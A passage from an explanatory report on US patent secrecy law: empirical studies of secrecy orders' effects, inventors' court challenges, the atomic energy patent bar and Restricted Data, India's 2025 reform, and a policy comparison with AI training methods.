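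While the order lasted, inventions in the first group each received 1.35 fewer citations on average. The economists describe this as a fall of about 40 per cent, relative to the average of 3.31 across both groups. Relative to the comparison group's average of 3.72, the fall is 36 per cent. A statistical model better suited to counts gives 29 per cent. The gap did not close in the five years after publication. The economists also found a fall when they counted patents with similar text instead of citations.

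De Rassenfosse and colleagues ran several checks:

- **Short orders.** Orders of less than a year should have had no effect, because the office did not then publish applications before grant and a typical examination took about 23 months. They found no significant effect. The estimate for the secrecy period itself is too imprecise to rule out a 40 per cent fall, but the one that runs to five years after publication does rule out a fall of the size found for long orders.
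- **Hidden inventions.** Companies in sensitive fields might have kept inventing and stopped filing. But citations from companies that were not Pentagon contractors fell by more than those from contractors, and citations also fell in patent classes where no secrecy order had appeared.
- **Distance.** There was no significant fall in citations from within 500 kilometres, but a clear one from further away. Engineers who work near each other can pick up ideas without reading patents, so this suggests that written disclosure matters most to people at a distance.

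The economists infer that patents help to spread knowledge, which legal scholars have disputed. Their evidence better supports the broader claim that secrecy hinders the spread of knowledge, because a secrecy order can stop conference talks, papers and sales as well as the patent, and they say they cannot tell which of these losses matters most. They also treat all orders alike, so the strictest type may do more damage than their average estimate.

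They also say that the Act achieves its purpose by making secret technology less visible. The evidence for this is weaker, because a secrecy order is meant to stop foreigners from learning of an invention, and their counts exclude citations from outside the United States and so measure only how much Americans failed to learn.

### How far the results carry over

The war is a reason for caution about Gross's results. Many firms sold to the government, and contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Gross therefore analyses firms inside and outside the war effort separately, and finds that the harm falls on those outside it. Most current orders cover inventions by government employees and contractors, so on this evidence the typical order today may do its owner little harm, while an order on an independent start-up could do a great deal. Gross also argues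 that the American civilian economy, unlike Europe's, kept functioning during the war. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no significant difference between orders from the Cold War and later ones, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a crisis.

Selection is harder to deal with. Gross's method fails if officials became choosier as the war went on, because the later secret patents would then have been better inventions to begin with. Reviewers ordered secrecy for about 25 per cent of the applications they saw in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945, which suggests they became less choosy, if anything. Longer secrecy also did not reduce owners' citations to their own earlier patents, which makes sense because owners already knew what was in them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues rely on matching that makes the older patents look equally promising up to the date of the order, but this cannot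 rule out that officials saw something in the secret inventions that citation counts miss.

Both studies also cover only inventions that the government eventually released. The orders in the later study lasted 4.1 years on average, and Vernhes (2025), in *Patent Secrecy and Defense Innovation*, reports an average of under four years in a newer collection of declassified American and Chinese patents. These averages exclude the thousands of orders still in force. Secrecy can last much longer than the averages suggest: two cryptography applications from the Second World War became patents only in 2000. Vernhes also finds that countries use patent secrecy more when they feel more threatened, and expects its use to grow, but does not estimate its effect on later invention.

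Faster communication could change these results in either direction, and neither study tests this. In the 1940s, research staff read journals and patents in company libraries, and even the later study stops at applications filed in 2000. Today a published idea reaches more people sooner, so withholding it could do more harm. But a rival may also come up with the same idea within months, in which case secrecy achieves little and does little harm. The nearest recent evidence concerns ordinary patents. An article from CEPR, a network of economists, reports that patenting and research spending rose after the United States began to publish applications at 18 months, although 26 Nobel laureates had warned that early disclosure would stifle invention. Boot and Vladimirov (2025), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, find a more mixed response to a reform that made applications public. Some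 firms patented more, while others patented less and relied more on trade secrets.

The technologies differ too. Of the 725 secret patents that de Rassenfosse and colleagues could match, 50 were in the class that includes radar, 33 were in ammunition and explosives, and only 18 were in the main class for computers and data processing. An estimate based mostly on hardware may be a poor guide to software, which competitors can often copy or rebuild without a factory.

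Nobody has shown that secrecy orders slowed American technology as a whole. The fields with the most wartime orders grew faster than others both before and after the war. Gross suggests from this that the total damage may have been limited, but cautions that there is no clean comparison group to show whether those fields would have grown even faster without the orders.

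## Inventors who challenged secrecy orders in court

American courts have heard inventors' claims for compensation over secrecy orders since the 1950s, and most inventors in the published cases received little or nothing. An inventor has to prove how much the order cost their business, which often had not yet sold anything. Very few inventors have also argued that secrecy orders violate the Constitution, and none has won on that ground.

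### The right to compensation

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for secrecy orders in 35 U.S.C. § 183. An inventor can claim compensation for damage from the order, for the government's use of the invention, or both. People who made the invention while working full-time for the government cannot claim.

An inventor can first seek compensation from the agency that asked for the order. The inventor may file this claim once the patent office gives notice that the application would be allowable without the order, and must file it within six years after the patent issues. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it thinks fair. For example, if the agency values the loss at $200,000 and the inventor wants $1 million, the agency can pay $150,000, and the U.S. Code allows the inventor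 to sue for the rest. The inventor can file the suit in their local federal court or in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which hears money claims against the government.

Alternatively, the inventor can skip the agency, wait until the order ends and the patent issues, and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

Neither route helps an inventor whose application fails. For example, a company that loses two years of sales to a secrecy order can recover nothing under section 183 if its product turns out to be too obvious to patent.

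The original draft of the 1951 Act paid only for government use of an invention. Congress added compensation for damage caused by the secrecy order itself after the Department of Defense and the aircraft industry asked for it, as the federal district court in Massachusetts recounts in *Weiss v. United States* (2001). The department had never received such a claim under the wartime law and expected the amounts to be hard to calculate.

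### A trial behind closed doors

In 1941 Otto Halpern thought of a way to hide objects from radar. He developed it during the war at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under a contract that let him keep ownership of the original discovery. He applied for a patent in March 1945, and a secrecy order followed in May. In 1951 the patent office told him that 14 of his claims were patentable. The armed services refused to compensate him, and he sued in 1956, while the order was still in force.

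The government replied that Halpern had to wait until the order ended and that no law allowed a secret trial. It also invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would harm national security. If the whole subject of a case is secret, a court may have to dismiss it.

In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers New York, rejected all three arguments. The wartime law had let inventors sue only if they eventually received a patent, but Congress had put no such condition on the new claim to the agency, so Halpern did not have to wait. The court also reasoned that Congress must have known a public trial of a secret invention was impossible, and so must have meant judges to hold closed ones. Finally, every case of this kind involves military secrets, so if the privilege applied in the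 usual way, the right to compensation would exist "only at the mercy of government officials". The court therefore read the Act as waiving the privilege wherever a closed trial would be safe.

The appeal judges did not think it would be difficult to keep a closed trial secure. Halpern said that the witnesses already knew about the invention and that the Navy's own typists could record the testimony. But the judges left the trial judge free to refuse a closed trial if it carried a serious risk of a leak. They also stressed that Halpern was not asking for secrets, whereas the plaintiffs in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading case on the state secrets privilege, had wanted the Air Force's report on a fatal plane crash.

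### Proving a loss

Once inventors could get into court, they had to show that secrecy had cost them money. James Constant, a radar engineer, had designed coded labels that radar could read from passing railway wagons and shipping containers. The secrecy order of May 1970 surprised him because the military had already declassified the type of radar involved. He petitioned within five days, asking how anyone could use a device that reads "labels off boxcars" against the country. The patent office took almost eleven months to refuse, then lifted the order in August 1971 after he appealed. He received a patent in September 1972 and sued one day before the six-year time limit expired.

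The government argued that the inventor could not be compensated because the secrecy order had not delayed the patent. In 1980 Judge Davis of the Court of Claims rejected that argument, ruling that an inventor who waits for the patent before suing needs to show only that an order once covered the application and caused a loss. But Davis also considered the 1951 congressional hearings, where witnesses had expected courts to demand "actual damages" and reject speculation.

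That standard defeated Constant, the only witness at the trial. In *Constant v. United States* (1982), the Claims Court, the successor to the Court of Claims, rejected all five parts of the claim:

- **Lost profits.** Constant asked for $165,523. Two banks had refused loans without mentioning the order, and no potential customer testified. The railways' trade association did return a proposal because of the order, but the railways were already installing a rival optical system. In July 1971, 92 per cent of the freight cars in one sample carried its labels.
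- **Business losses.** Constant's company had lost $62,184 over eight years, but it was also handling at least 30 unrelated patent applications, and Constant had not separated the costs.
- **The cost of fighting the order.** Constant claimed about $4,700 for time and lawyers. The judge held that section 183 does not cover such costs.
- **The right to compete.** The judge saw no difference between this and lost profits.
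- **Late foreign applications.** Everyone agreed that the order had caused a delay, but Britain and France granted patents anyway, and Constant showed no loss from it.

The judge faulted Constant for never asking permission to show the invention to customers. This looks unfair, because Davis had ruled two years earlier that Constant's petition to lift the order amounted to such a request. The point probably did not change the result, since no American market for these systems had developed.

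Richard Weiss invented "smart wing skins", bundles of optical fibre built into an aircraft's wing to measure the forces on it. The patent office issued type 1 secrecy orders, the mildest kind, in 1990 and 1992 and lifted them in 1996. Weiss could discuss the invention with American customers and apply for patents in 17 other countries, but he never applied abroad, apparently because of a misleading waiver clause in the orders. He sued for damages, arguing that the government had in effect taken a free option on the technology. A court in Massachusetts ruled that a secrecy order by itself does not entitle anyone to damages. The judge thought Weiss had proved that the idea was clever but not that it had any value, since he could point to no customer or licence and nobody had ever used the invention.

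Alton Hornback's invention was a missile guidance system, and the secrecy order on it was much stricter. Hornback sued while the order was in force and agreed not to pursue his claim for government use until it ended. The trial court found no real evidence of loss. It also held that section 183 is the only remedy for a secrecy order, so Hornback could not bring a separate constitutional claim for taken property. The Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, upheld this in *Alton B. Hornback v. United States* (1993). By 2010 Hornback had a patent and had returned to that court, seeking payment for the government's use of the invention after the patent issued. Judge Rader ruled that section 183 does not cover such use. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court reasoned that because the right to apply for compensation expires six years after the patent issues, it must concern use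 before the patent issues.

The Indiana Lawyer's *Congratulations, your genius patent is now a military secret* describes a Catch-22 in which private inventors cannot win compensation because a secret invention has no market. This fairly describes the strictest orders but fits Constant and Weiss less well, because both could still approach some buyers. Constant could show the labels to federal agencies, which turned them down, and Weiss could approach any American company. An inventor under a stricter order would have no such rejections to explain, but also no evidence of demand. In *Linick v. USA* (2012), the Court of Federal Claims still decided the case on proof of actual damage and its cause.

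A company would have a better chance if it were already selling the product when the order arrived. If the Pittsburgh robot company in the earlier example had a signed contract with a warehouse chain, and the chain cancelled it in a letter citing the secrecy order as the reason, the company could show both the amount of its loss and the cause, which Constant and Weiss failed to do.

Government use can be easier to value because there may be units to count. Dignan's *Patents* describes how Farrand Optical gave its engineering information for a gun sight to a second manufacturer at the government's request. The Air Force bought that manufacturer's sights, and Farrand won more than $650,000 at trial. An appeal panel overturned the award in 1962 because it thought Farrand had sued in the wrong court. According to Judge Moore, writing in 1963, the full appeal court then split evenly, which left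 intact Farrand's right to sue in the trial court.

An inventor who claims compensation for the government's use of an invention may have to prove that the use resulted from the disclosure in the patent application. Finnegan's *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010) reports that the Federal Circuit sent a claim by Honeywell back to the lower court to decide whether the law requires that link and whether it existed in this case. If the law does, an inventor gets nothing for the use when military engineers have come up with the same idea independently.

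### The inventor who asked for an order

In one unusual case, an inventor wanted a secrecy order and the government refused to impose one. Farag had applied for a patent on a cheap, fast way to separate the uranium isotope used in bombs and reactors, and feared that publication would help terrorists. The Departments of Defense and Energy declined to request an order, so Farag sued to force one. Nestor recounts that Farag later also asked for $500 million in damages.

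The judge dismissed the case in August 2007. According to Chicago IP Litigation's *Court Cannot Force PTO to Issue a Secrecy Order* (2007), the Act lets an applicant appeal against an order but not against the refusal of one. Farag also lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent personal injury that a court can remedy. The judge called the threat of terrorism or nuclear annihilation from someone reading the application "too remote and generalized".

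The judge made this remark when deciding whether Farag personally faced an injury, and the agencies responsible for nuclear security had already decided not to act. Nestor's view that the remark casts doubt on all secrecy orders, because they rest on the same kind of fear, therefore reads too much into it. The case better supports Nestor's more modest point that even an inventor who is certain an invention is dangerous cannot predict whether an order will follow.

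### A settlement for $63,000

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic invented a way to protect military and civilian aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The Air Force had their patent application placed under a secrecy order. In May 2014 the couple sued for compensation and argued, in the alternative, that the order violated their rights to free speech under the First Amendment and to property and fair procedure under the Fifth. They pointed out that they could not describe the invention to potential customers.

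The order had ended by the time the judge ruled in September 2015. The Air Force argued that any restriction on the couple's speech was therefore a past injury, which a court could no longer remedy, and the judge agreed. Part of the case survived, and the government settled it ten weeks later for $63,000, according to documents collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

The settlement shows that a private inventor can get something, but it set no precedent on how to value a secret invention. It also left the constitutional question open. Nestor's search of legal databases found only two cases in which a plaintiff had challenged a secrecy order on free speech grounds, and in one of them the plaintiff could not identify a secrecy order. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) concluded that no challenge had changed the Act.

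### The constitutional argument

A secrecy order is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. American courts distrust such bans more than punishment afterwards, because a ban prevents people from judging the speech for themselves. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that any prior restraint bears "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it. Lawyers often use the test from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, which is whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

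The Invention Secrecy Act sets a much lower bar than the government faced in the Pentagon Papers case, where it had to go to court and prove its claim. Under the Act, an agency need only believe that disclosure would be "detrimental", and no judge reviews that belief before the order takes effect. The inventor must obey first and then petition the patent office, which cannot lift the order until the agency tells it to.

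Nestor adds that a private inventor's information never belonged to the government. The newspapers won the Pentagon Papers case even though those documents were the government's own and classified. Courts do allow some prior restraints that stop people from using someone else's intellectual property, such as orders against copying a book or leaking a trade secret. A John Doe order differs because it stops inventors from describing their own work. The argument should also cover software, since American courts have treated source code as speech.

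Inventors have two further arguments under the Fifth Amendment. The first is that the government takes private property when it blocks a patent, and so owes compensation. Citrin (2007), in *Patent Secrecy Orders and the Fifth Amendment*, uses the example of an inventor whose application has passed examination but who can neither license the invention nor file abroad. In Constant's case, the government answered that a secrecy order merely regulates property, and compared it to the confinement of tuna boats after Pearl Harbor, for which a court had refused compensation. Davis did not need to settle the question, because section 183 provides compensation for losses whether or not they count as a taking. That leaves open what the Constitution requires for an inventor whom section 183 excludes, such as one whose application fails.

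The other Fifth Amendment argument concerns due process, the right to a fair procedure. Nestor argues that inventors have no realistic chance of a hearing on their free speech claim.

### The government's replies

The government can answer that applying for a patent is voluntary. In 1979 the director of the NSA said that if an inventor had published in academic journals instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". On this view, inventors accept the risk of secrecy when they seek the valuable legal right that a patent gives them.

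This reply would be a good defence of a law that only withheld the patent, but a secrecy order also forbids conference talks and private conversations about the invention, including ones that were legal the day before. An inventor who decides that the patent is not worth the silence cannot give up the patent and start talking. The reply also fits poorly with the purpose of the Act, because it is hard to argue that disclosure would be a disaster if the same inventor could have published the same design in a journal.

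The government can also point to section 183, which gives inventors a right to compensation. This is a strong answer to the property claim, because the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property if it pays. It is a weaker answer to the speech claim, because the First Amendment has no similar exception for paying people to keep quiet, and in practice the government has seldom paid much. A 1980 House committee report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

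The government's best reply is that some inventions would meet even the strictest test. The Supreme Court said in 1931 that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships, and in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. Publishing a reliable way to defeat the missile defences of aircraft already in service might be just as dangerous. Nestor accepts this and concludes that the Act as a whole may well be constitutional, even if a particular order is not.

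An inventor would therefore do better to challenge a single order than the whole Act. Type 1 orders look especially hard to defend under Stewart's test, since they let the owner sell the invention throughout the United States. But they restrict speech the least, so a court might apply a less strict test.

### The procedural trap

Nestor explains why no court has had to choose between these arguments. While an order is in force, the inventor has standing, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. Once the order ends, the inventor can speak freely but no longer has a current injury, as happened to the Damnjanovics. An inventor who sues before receiving an order also fails, because they cannot show that one is imminent.

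Nestor compares this to *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). The police had put Lyons in a chokehold during a traffic stop, but the Supreme Court refused to consider banning chokeholds because Lyons could not show that he was likely to be choked again. An inventor whose order has ended would likewise struggle to show that another is likely.

Inventors have been able to sue for compensation while a secrecy order was in force. Halpern won the right to a closed trial during an order. Hornback also sued during an order, but lost for lack of evidence rather than because of the state secrets privilege. The privilege is a greater obstacle when inventors need the government's secrets to prove their case. Eugene Clift, who had invented a cipher system, suspected that the government was using it and asked to see contracts for its cipher machines. The NSA's director swore that the contracts were secret,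 and the trial judge dismissed the case. In *Clift v. United States* (1979), the Second Circuit agreed that Clift could not have the documents but revived the suit. It suggested that he wait, since the machines might become obsolete and the government might then release some information.

A free speech claim looks more like Clift's case than Halpern's, because a judge deciding whether disclosure would cause grave harm needs to know the agency's reasons, and those may be more secret than the invention. The Halpern court also based the waiver of the privilege on section 183, which deals only with compensation, so another court might well decide that the waiver does not cover a constitutional claim. Nestor's trap is therefore a serious obstacle to the free speech claim, which matters most to the argument, even though inventors seeking money have sometimes avoided the trap.

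The state secrets privilege can defeat patent suits outside the secrecy order system. In 2026 the government used it to win dismissal of a suit accusing it of infringing a patent and copyright on object-identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. A granted patent is public, so the sensitive matter in such a case is usually what the government built or how it used it. Under a secrecy order the invention itself is secret, but the inventor already knows it. An ordinary infringement suit also falls outside section 183, so the owner cannot rely on the Halpern waiver.

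Judges may also have become more used to dismissing cases under the state secrets privilege since 1958. *Privilege-Wise and Patent (and Trade Secret) Foolish* (2009) cites a Senate committee's finding that the George W. Bush administration invoked the privilege in over 25 per cent more cases a year than earlier administrations, and sought dismissal in over 90 per cent more.

### Nestor's proposed reforms

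Nestor wants better ways for judges to review a case while the application is still classified. Courts already have some of the tools, including sealed filings, private inspection of documents and judges with security clearances. A statute could extend the Halpern approach to constitutional claims and require the agency to explain its reasons to the judge in private. The judge would then test those reasons, though the inventor might never see them.

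Nestor would also preserve an inventor's standing after an order ends, much as the law can pause a filing deadline for someone who was unable to sue in time. This would sacrifice little secrecy, since the invention would already be public. But standing is a constitutional requirement, so Congress cannot simply waive it. Congress could instead let inventors claim nominal damages, a token sum, for a past violation. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such a claim can be enough for a case to continue.

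Nestor's remaining proposal would tighten the Act by restricting the grace period for inventions that fall under it, so an inventor who disclosed one before filing could lose the right to a patent. Nestor considers this fair only if the government also publishes a usable version of the security category list, and points out that Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few redactions. Officials could object that hostile readers can combine harmless-looking entries to discover a weakness. Even with fair warning, the change would only deter disclosure, because taking away the patent would not make a published invention secret again.

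## The atomic energy laws and technology that cannot be patented

Officials judge applications one at a time under the Invention Secrecy Act, but Congress wrote rules for the whole field of nuclear weapons. Since 1946, American law has barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. It also treats information on how to build such weapons as secret, even when a private person works it out alone. Before Congress passed these rules, the government had tried to patent the atomic bomb itself.

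### Patenting the bomb

In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt directed officials to control the atomic bomb programme through patents as far as possible. The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the programme, describes how they did it. New research contracts let a government official decide who would own each invention, and lawyers renegotiated older contracts that had left ownership with the contractor. Before receiving their final payment, contractors had to certify that someone had checked every laboratory notebook for unreported inventions.

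By the end of 1946 the project's patent lawyers had logged 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 for filing. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, gives 2,100 as the number of applications filed, but the figure in the official history is below 1,800, including those filed in Britain and Canada. At the project's request, the patent office put nearly all the applications under secrecy orders, and it kept the most sensitive in separate safes. One 1945 application, on a corrosion test for uranium enrichment equipment, became a patent only in 2004.

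The US government sought patents on its atomic weapons work to control the technology within the United States, especially after the war. In a radio report carried by WVIA (2008), Wellerstein called the programme "an attempt to get a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". As the law professor Randal Picker (2014) remarks, nobody can have expected an enemy to attack the United States while respecting its patents. Officials feared that scientists who owned key patents would use them to influence atomic policy. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, tried to use his patents this way. General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told Szilard to sign over the rights or leave, and Szilard signed. Officials also worried that someone abroad would patent the technology first, and French physicists had already filed applications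 on nuclear reactors.

The programme gave the government ownership, but it could not stop spies. A secret 1944 application for a method of enriching uranium listed Klaus Fuchs as one of its three inventors. Fuchs went to prison in 1950 for spying on the project and was working in East Germany when the patent issued in 1965.

### What Congress barred in 1946 and 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 handed the programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act barred patents on inventions useful solely in producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) or in using such material or atomic energy in a military weapon. It also revoked existing patents on such inventions. If a patented invention had other uses as well, the owner lost only the rights over the atomic uses. The government owed compensation in both cases.

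This bar covered a good deal of civilian technology because reactors also need fissionable material. According to *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006), the chairman of the House Patents Committee called the proposal "the end of the patent system", and two advisers who had helped draft the law later defended it as a "socialist island" in a private economy.

Congress narrowed the bar in 1954. According to *Incentives & Awards*, an appendix to a 1976 government report on patent policy, the fear that private companies would develop atomic weapons had faded, and President Eisenhower wanted to let them develop atomic energy. The current rule, in section 2181 of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, denies a patent only to an invention "useful solely" in using special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium) or atomic energy in an atomic weapon.

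Section 2181 has a milder rule for dual-use inventions: the inventor can get a patent, but it gives no rights over use in atomic weapons. An engineer who invents an alloy that suits both power reactors and warheads can charge the power company for using it, but not the weapons laboratory.

The word "solely" may allow a patent on a bomb component if the patent is carefully drafted to describe a more general use. Wellerstein describes a pressure switch that helped set off the first atomic bombs at the right height. The government patented it in 1967 as a device for airborne bombs in general, although the drawings show the same cable harness as the Nagasaki bomb. Another switch fired that bomb's detonators at the same instant, and its patent describes it only as closing electrical circuits simultaneously.

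However, the definition of a weapon can work against an inventor. *In re Brueckner* (1980), a Court of Customs and Patent Appeals case, concerned fuel pellets for laser fusion, which researchers hope will one day generate electricity. The patent office's appeal board had refused the patent, reasoning that the Act counts a device as an atomic weapon if its "principal purpose" is weapons development, and that weapons research had so far been the main use of such pellets. On the board's reading, a technology with possible civilian uses cannot be patented if the military uses it first.

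### Reports, notices and ownership

The nuclear law also applies to inventors who avoid secrecy orders by never applying for a patent. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must send the government a complete description within 180 days of having reason to believe it is useful for this, unless they file a patent application describing it in that time. This duty covers far more than weapons, and it applies even to a company that would rather keep its invention a trade secret. It only works if the inventor knows about it and complies. The government must normally keep the reports confidential.

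The patent office must also notify the energy authorities, now the Department of Energy, of every application that discloses a reportable invention, and give them access to it. Under the patent office manual, as reproduced in BlueIron IP's *Barred by Atomic Energy Act*, this includes applications that merely "purport to disclose" such an invention, so officials also see ideas that won't work.

Under section 2182, the government owns any nuclear invention conceived under a contract with the energy authorities, even if it put no money into the contract. Every applicant for a nuclear patent must state under oath how the invention came about, and the agency then has 90 days to claim the patent. In *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the agency claimed some chemical compounds because they were "useful" in atomic energy. The patent office sided with the agency, but the appeal court reversed the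 decision in 1974.

A further rule prevents a patent in this field if the American atomic energy programme already had secret knowledge of the invention, although in most fields someone else's secret knowledge does not normally prevent a patent. An engineer with no connection to the government who independently invents a reactor part could lose the patent because a government laboratory had secretly built the same part decades earlier, even though the engineer had no way of finding out.

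### Claims before the Patent Compensation Board

Congress created the Patent Compensation Board in 1946 to hear claims for money. Under section 2187 of the U.S. Code, patent owners can ask for compensation for revoked rights, or for a royalty if the government has forced them to license a patent. An inventor who is entitled to neither but reported the invention as the law requires can ask for a discretionary award. The agency must consider how useful, new and important the invention is, and how far federal money paid for it. For compensation and awards, it also considers how much anyone has used the invention.

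The best-documented claim concerned Enrico Fermi's 1940 patent on slowing neutrons, which makes them much better at triggering nuclear reactions. Fermi and colleagues had done the work in Rome. In October 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, agreed to a price of about $900,000, according to Turchetti, but the new Commission did not honour the agreement. The inventors' business agent filed a formal claim for $1.9 million in 1948. The Commission's lawyer denied that the process was essential to the bomb, and conceded elsewhere that claimants were largely "working in the dark", because the evidence of what the government had used was secret.

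In 1950 the agent sued for $10 million, hoping the publicity would force a settlement. Within a month Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, had fled to the Soviet Union, which ruined the group's bargaining position. The Commission paid $300,000 in 1953, and each inventor kept about $28,000 after tax.

Four inventors of the basic plutonium chemistry, including Glenn Seaborg, did better. They had done most of the work before they had a government contract, so the government did not automatically own it, and in 1955 they received $100,000 each. Turchetti writes that these were the only two sets of patents to earn compensation. However, *Incentives & Awards*, an official review from 1976, counts four large settlements, including one for a method of enriching uranium, and is probably more reliable. The four settlements cost the government less than $1 million in total, though it had bought billions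 of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium that relied on the inventions.

By 1976 the Board had taken on 38 cases and decided 29, with a median time of three years and four months. One case lasted 18 years. Hobbs, who had designed valves that the government used extensively in its uranium plants, was among the unsuccessful claimants. The Fifth Circuit overturned the Board's refusal in 1967, but the Board held more hearings and refused again. The Commission also dismissed some claims as late, including one from 1958 because the inventor had not filed within six years of the 1946 Act (*Anderson v. United States Atomic Energy Com'n*, Seventh Circuit, 1963). At that time the Act set no such deadline for claims to the Board. The D.C. Circuit called the Commission's argument for a deadline a "strange reading of the statute" in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*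 (1963). By then Congress had added a six-year limit.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The atomic energy laws use a separate category called Restricted Data, rather than the patent bar, to stop inventors from publishing. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. This makes it much wider than the patent bar, although the government had declassified all but a few fields by 1976.

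Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that information the government owns or controls should be secret. Restricted Data needs no such decision. The definition covers information by subject, whatever its source, so a weapon design that a student works out from library books is Restricted Data as soon as the student thinks of it, and stays so unless officials declassify it. People often call such information "born secret". The reasoning is that a weapon design helps a foreign government just as much if a private citizen came up with it.

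The law forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court to stop the disclosure in advance, as it did in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for the magazine *The Progressive*. He wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

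The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government disagreed and added that it could restrain publication even of public facts if combining them created a grave danger. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in the article. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted Bethe's statement and found that the article included ideas "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that were not publicly available.

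Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. At the end of March he offered mediation and, when that failed, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban until a full trial.

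The ban did not last that long. Other newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

Warren had expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, but the government abandoned it. The case therefore leaves only one trial judge's view on whether the government may silence people who work out nuclear secrets for themselves. His opinion also leaves unsettled whether the government could do so without a special statute. Warren called the Atomic Energy Act a "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, but also wrote that the danger would have justified the ban even without the Act.

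The case also shows the practical limit of a born-secret rule. If one writer without access to classified documents can piece together a secret, others probably can too, and an injunction binds only the people the government has sued.

### India relaxes its bar

India's bar on atomic energy patents was broader than that of the United States, and India kept it for longer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1962 prohibited patents on atomic energy inventions generally, including their production, use and mining. Conventus Law's *India Opens Up SHANTI Nuclear Patent Regime* reports that this changed when the SHANTI Act came into force on 21 December 2025. The new Act allows patents on "the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and radiation". According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Amendment to Section 4 of the Patents Act 1970*, the bar remains for activities that the law reserves to the government and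 for inventions that the government considers sensitive or important to national security.

The Indian government wanted private companies to enter the industry, and the prospect of patents gives them a reason to invest in research. Congress made much the same change in 1954, eight years after its first law, whereas India waited 63 years. The American bar depends on what an invention is useful for, but India's depends partly on the government's opinion, so an Indian company may struggle to predict which inventions it can patent. SpicyIP's *‘Peace’ on the Nuclear Front* predicts "a confused ride". India's categorical bar became a problem as soon as the government wanted private investment, which suggests that such bars can cause difficulties after they are adopted.

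### Comparing nuclear weapons with AI

The American ban on patenting nuclear weapons inventions has worked in the sense that it has lasted, cost the government little and led to few disputes. No good evidence shows that the ban itself slowed any other country's weapons programme. Four features of nuclear weapons made the ban easy to administer, and AI training methods share few of them.

Since 1954 the bar has covered only inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon. There are few of these, and an examiner can usually recognise them. Most AI training methods have both civilian and military uses, so a bar on those useful solely in weapons would exclude almost none of them from patenting. A bar as broad as the 1946 law's would cover much of the software industry. Congress could try to define a narrower class, such as methods for training models to design pathogens, but these would probably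 overlap with methods for training models to design medicines.

Nuclear weapons also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are extremely hard to make. Someone with neither cannot build a bomb from a leaked design, so secrecy did not have to be perfect. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power needed to train a large model. It is expensive, but companies sell it openly for ordinary purposes, and some of the most valuable training methods reduce the amount needed. Better bomb designs can save material too, but they have never made it feasible for a private company to build a bomb.

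The third feature is that few private organisations worked on nuclear weapons, and those that did worked for the government. The Manhattan Project's patent lawyers dealt with 2,424 contracts and subcontracts, which gave the government ownership of most inventions before any patent bar existed. Most AI companies develop training methods with their own money, so the government has no contract through which to claim them. AI most resembles the nuclear case among the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A government could negotiate with those companies, but useful training ideas also come from universities and small firms around the world.

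An inventor who could not patent an atomic bomb component lost little, because only governments can lawfully buy atomic bombs and the component had no private market. AI training methods have an enormous private market, so to compensate their inventors fairly, a government might have to pay for years of lost commercial profits, which would cost far more than the four nuclear settlements did. If it paid nothing, companies would turn to trade secrecy and academics would publish. To stop academics from publishing, Congress would need something like Restricted Data for AI, which would make it risky for researchers to discuss their own ideas before they knew whether the law covered them.

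## The cryptography disputes of the 1970s and 1980s

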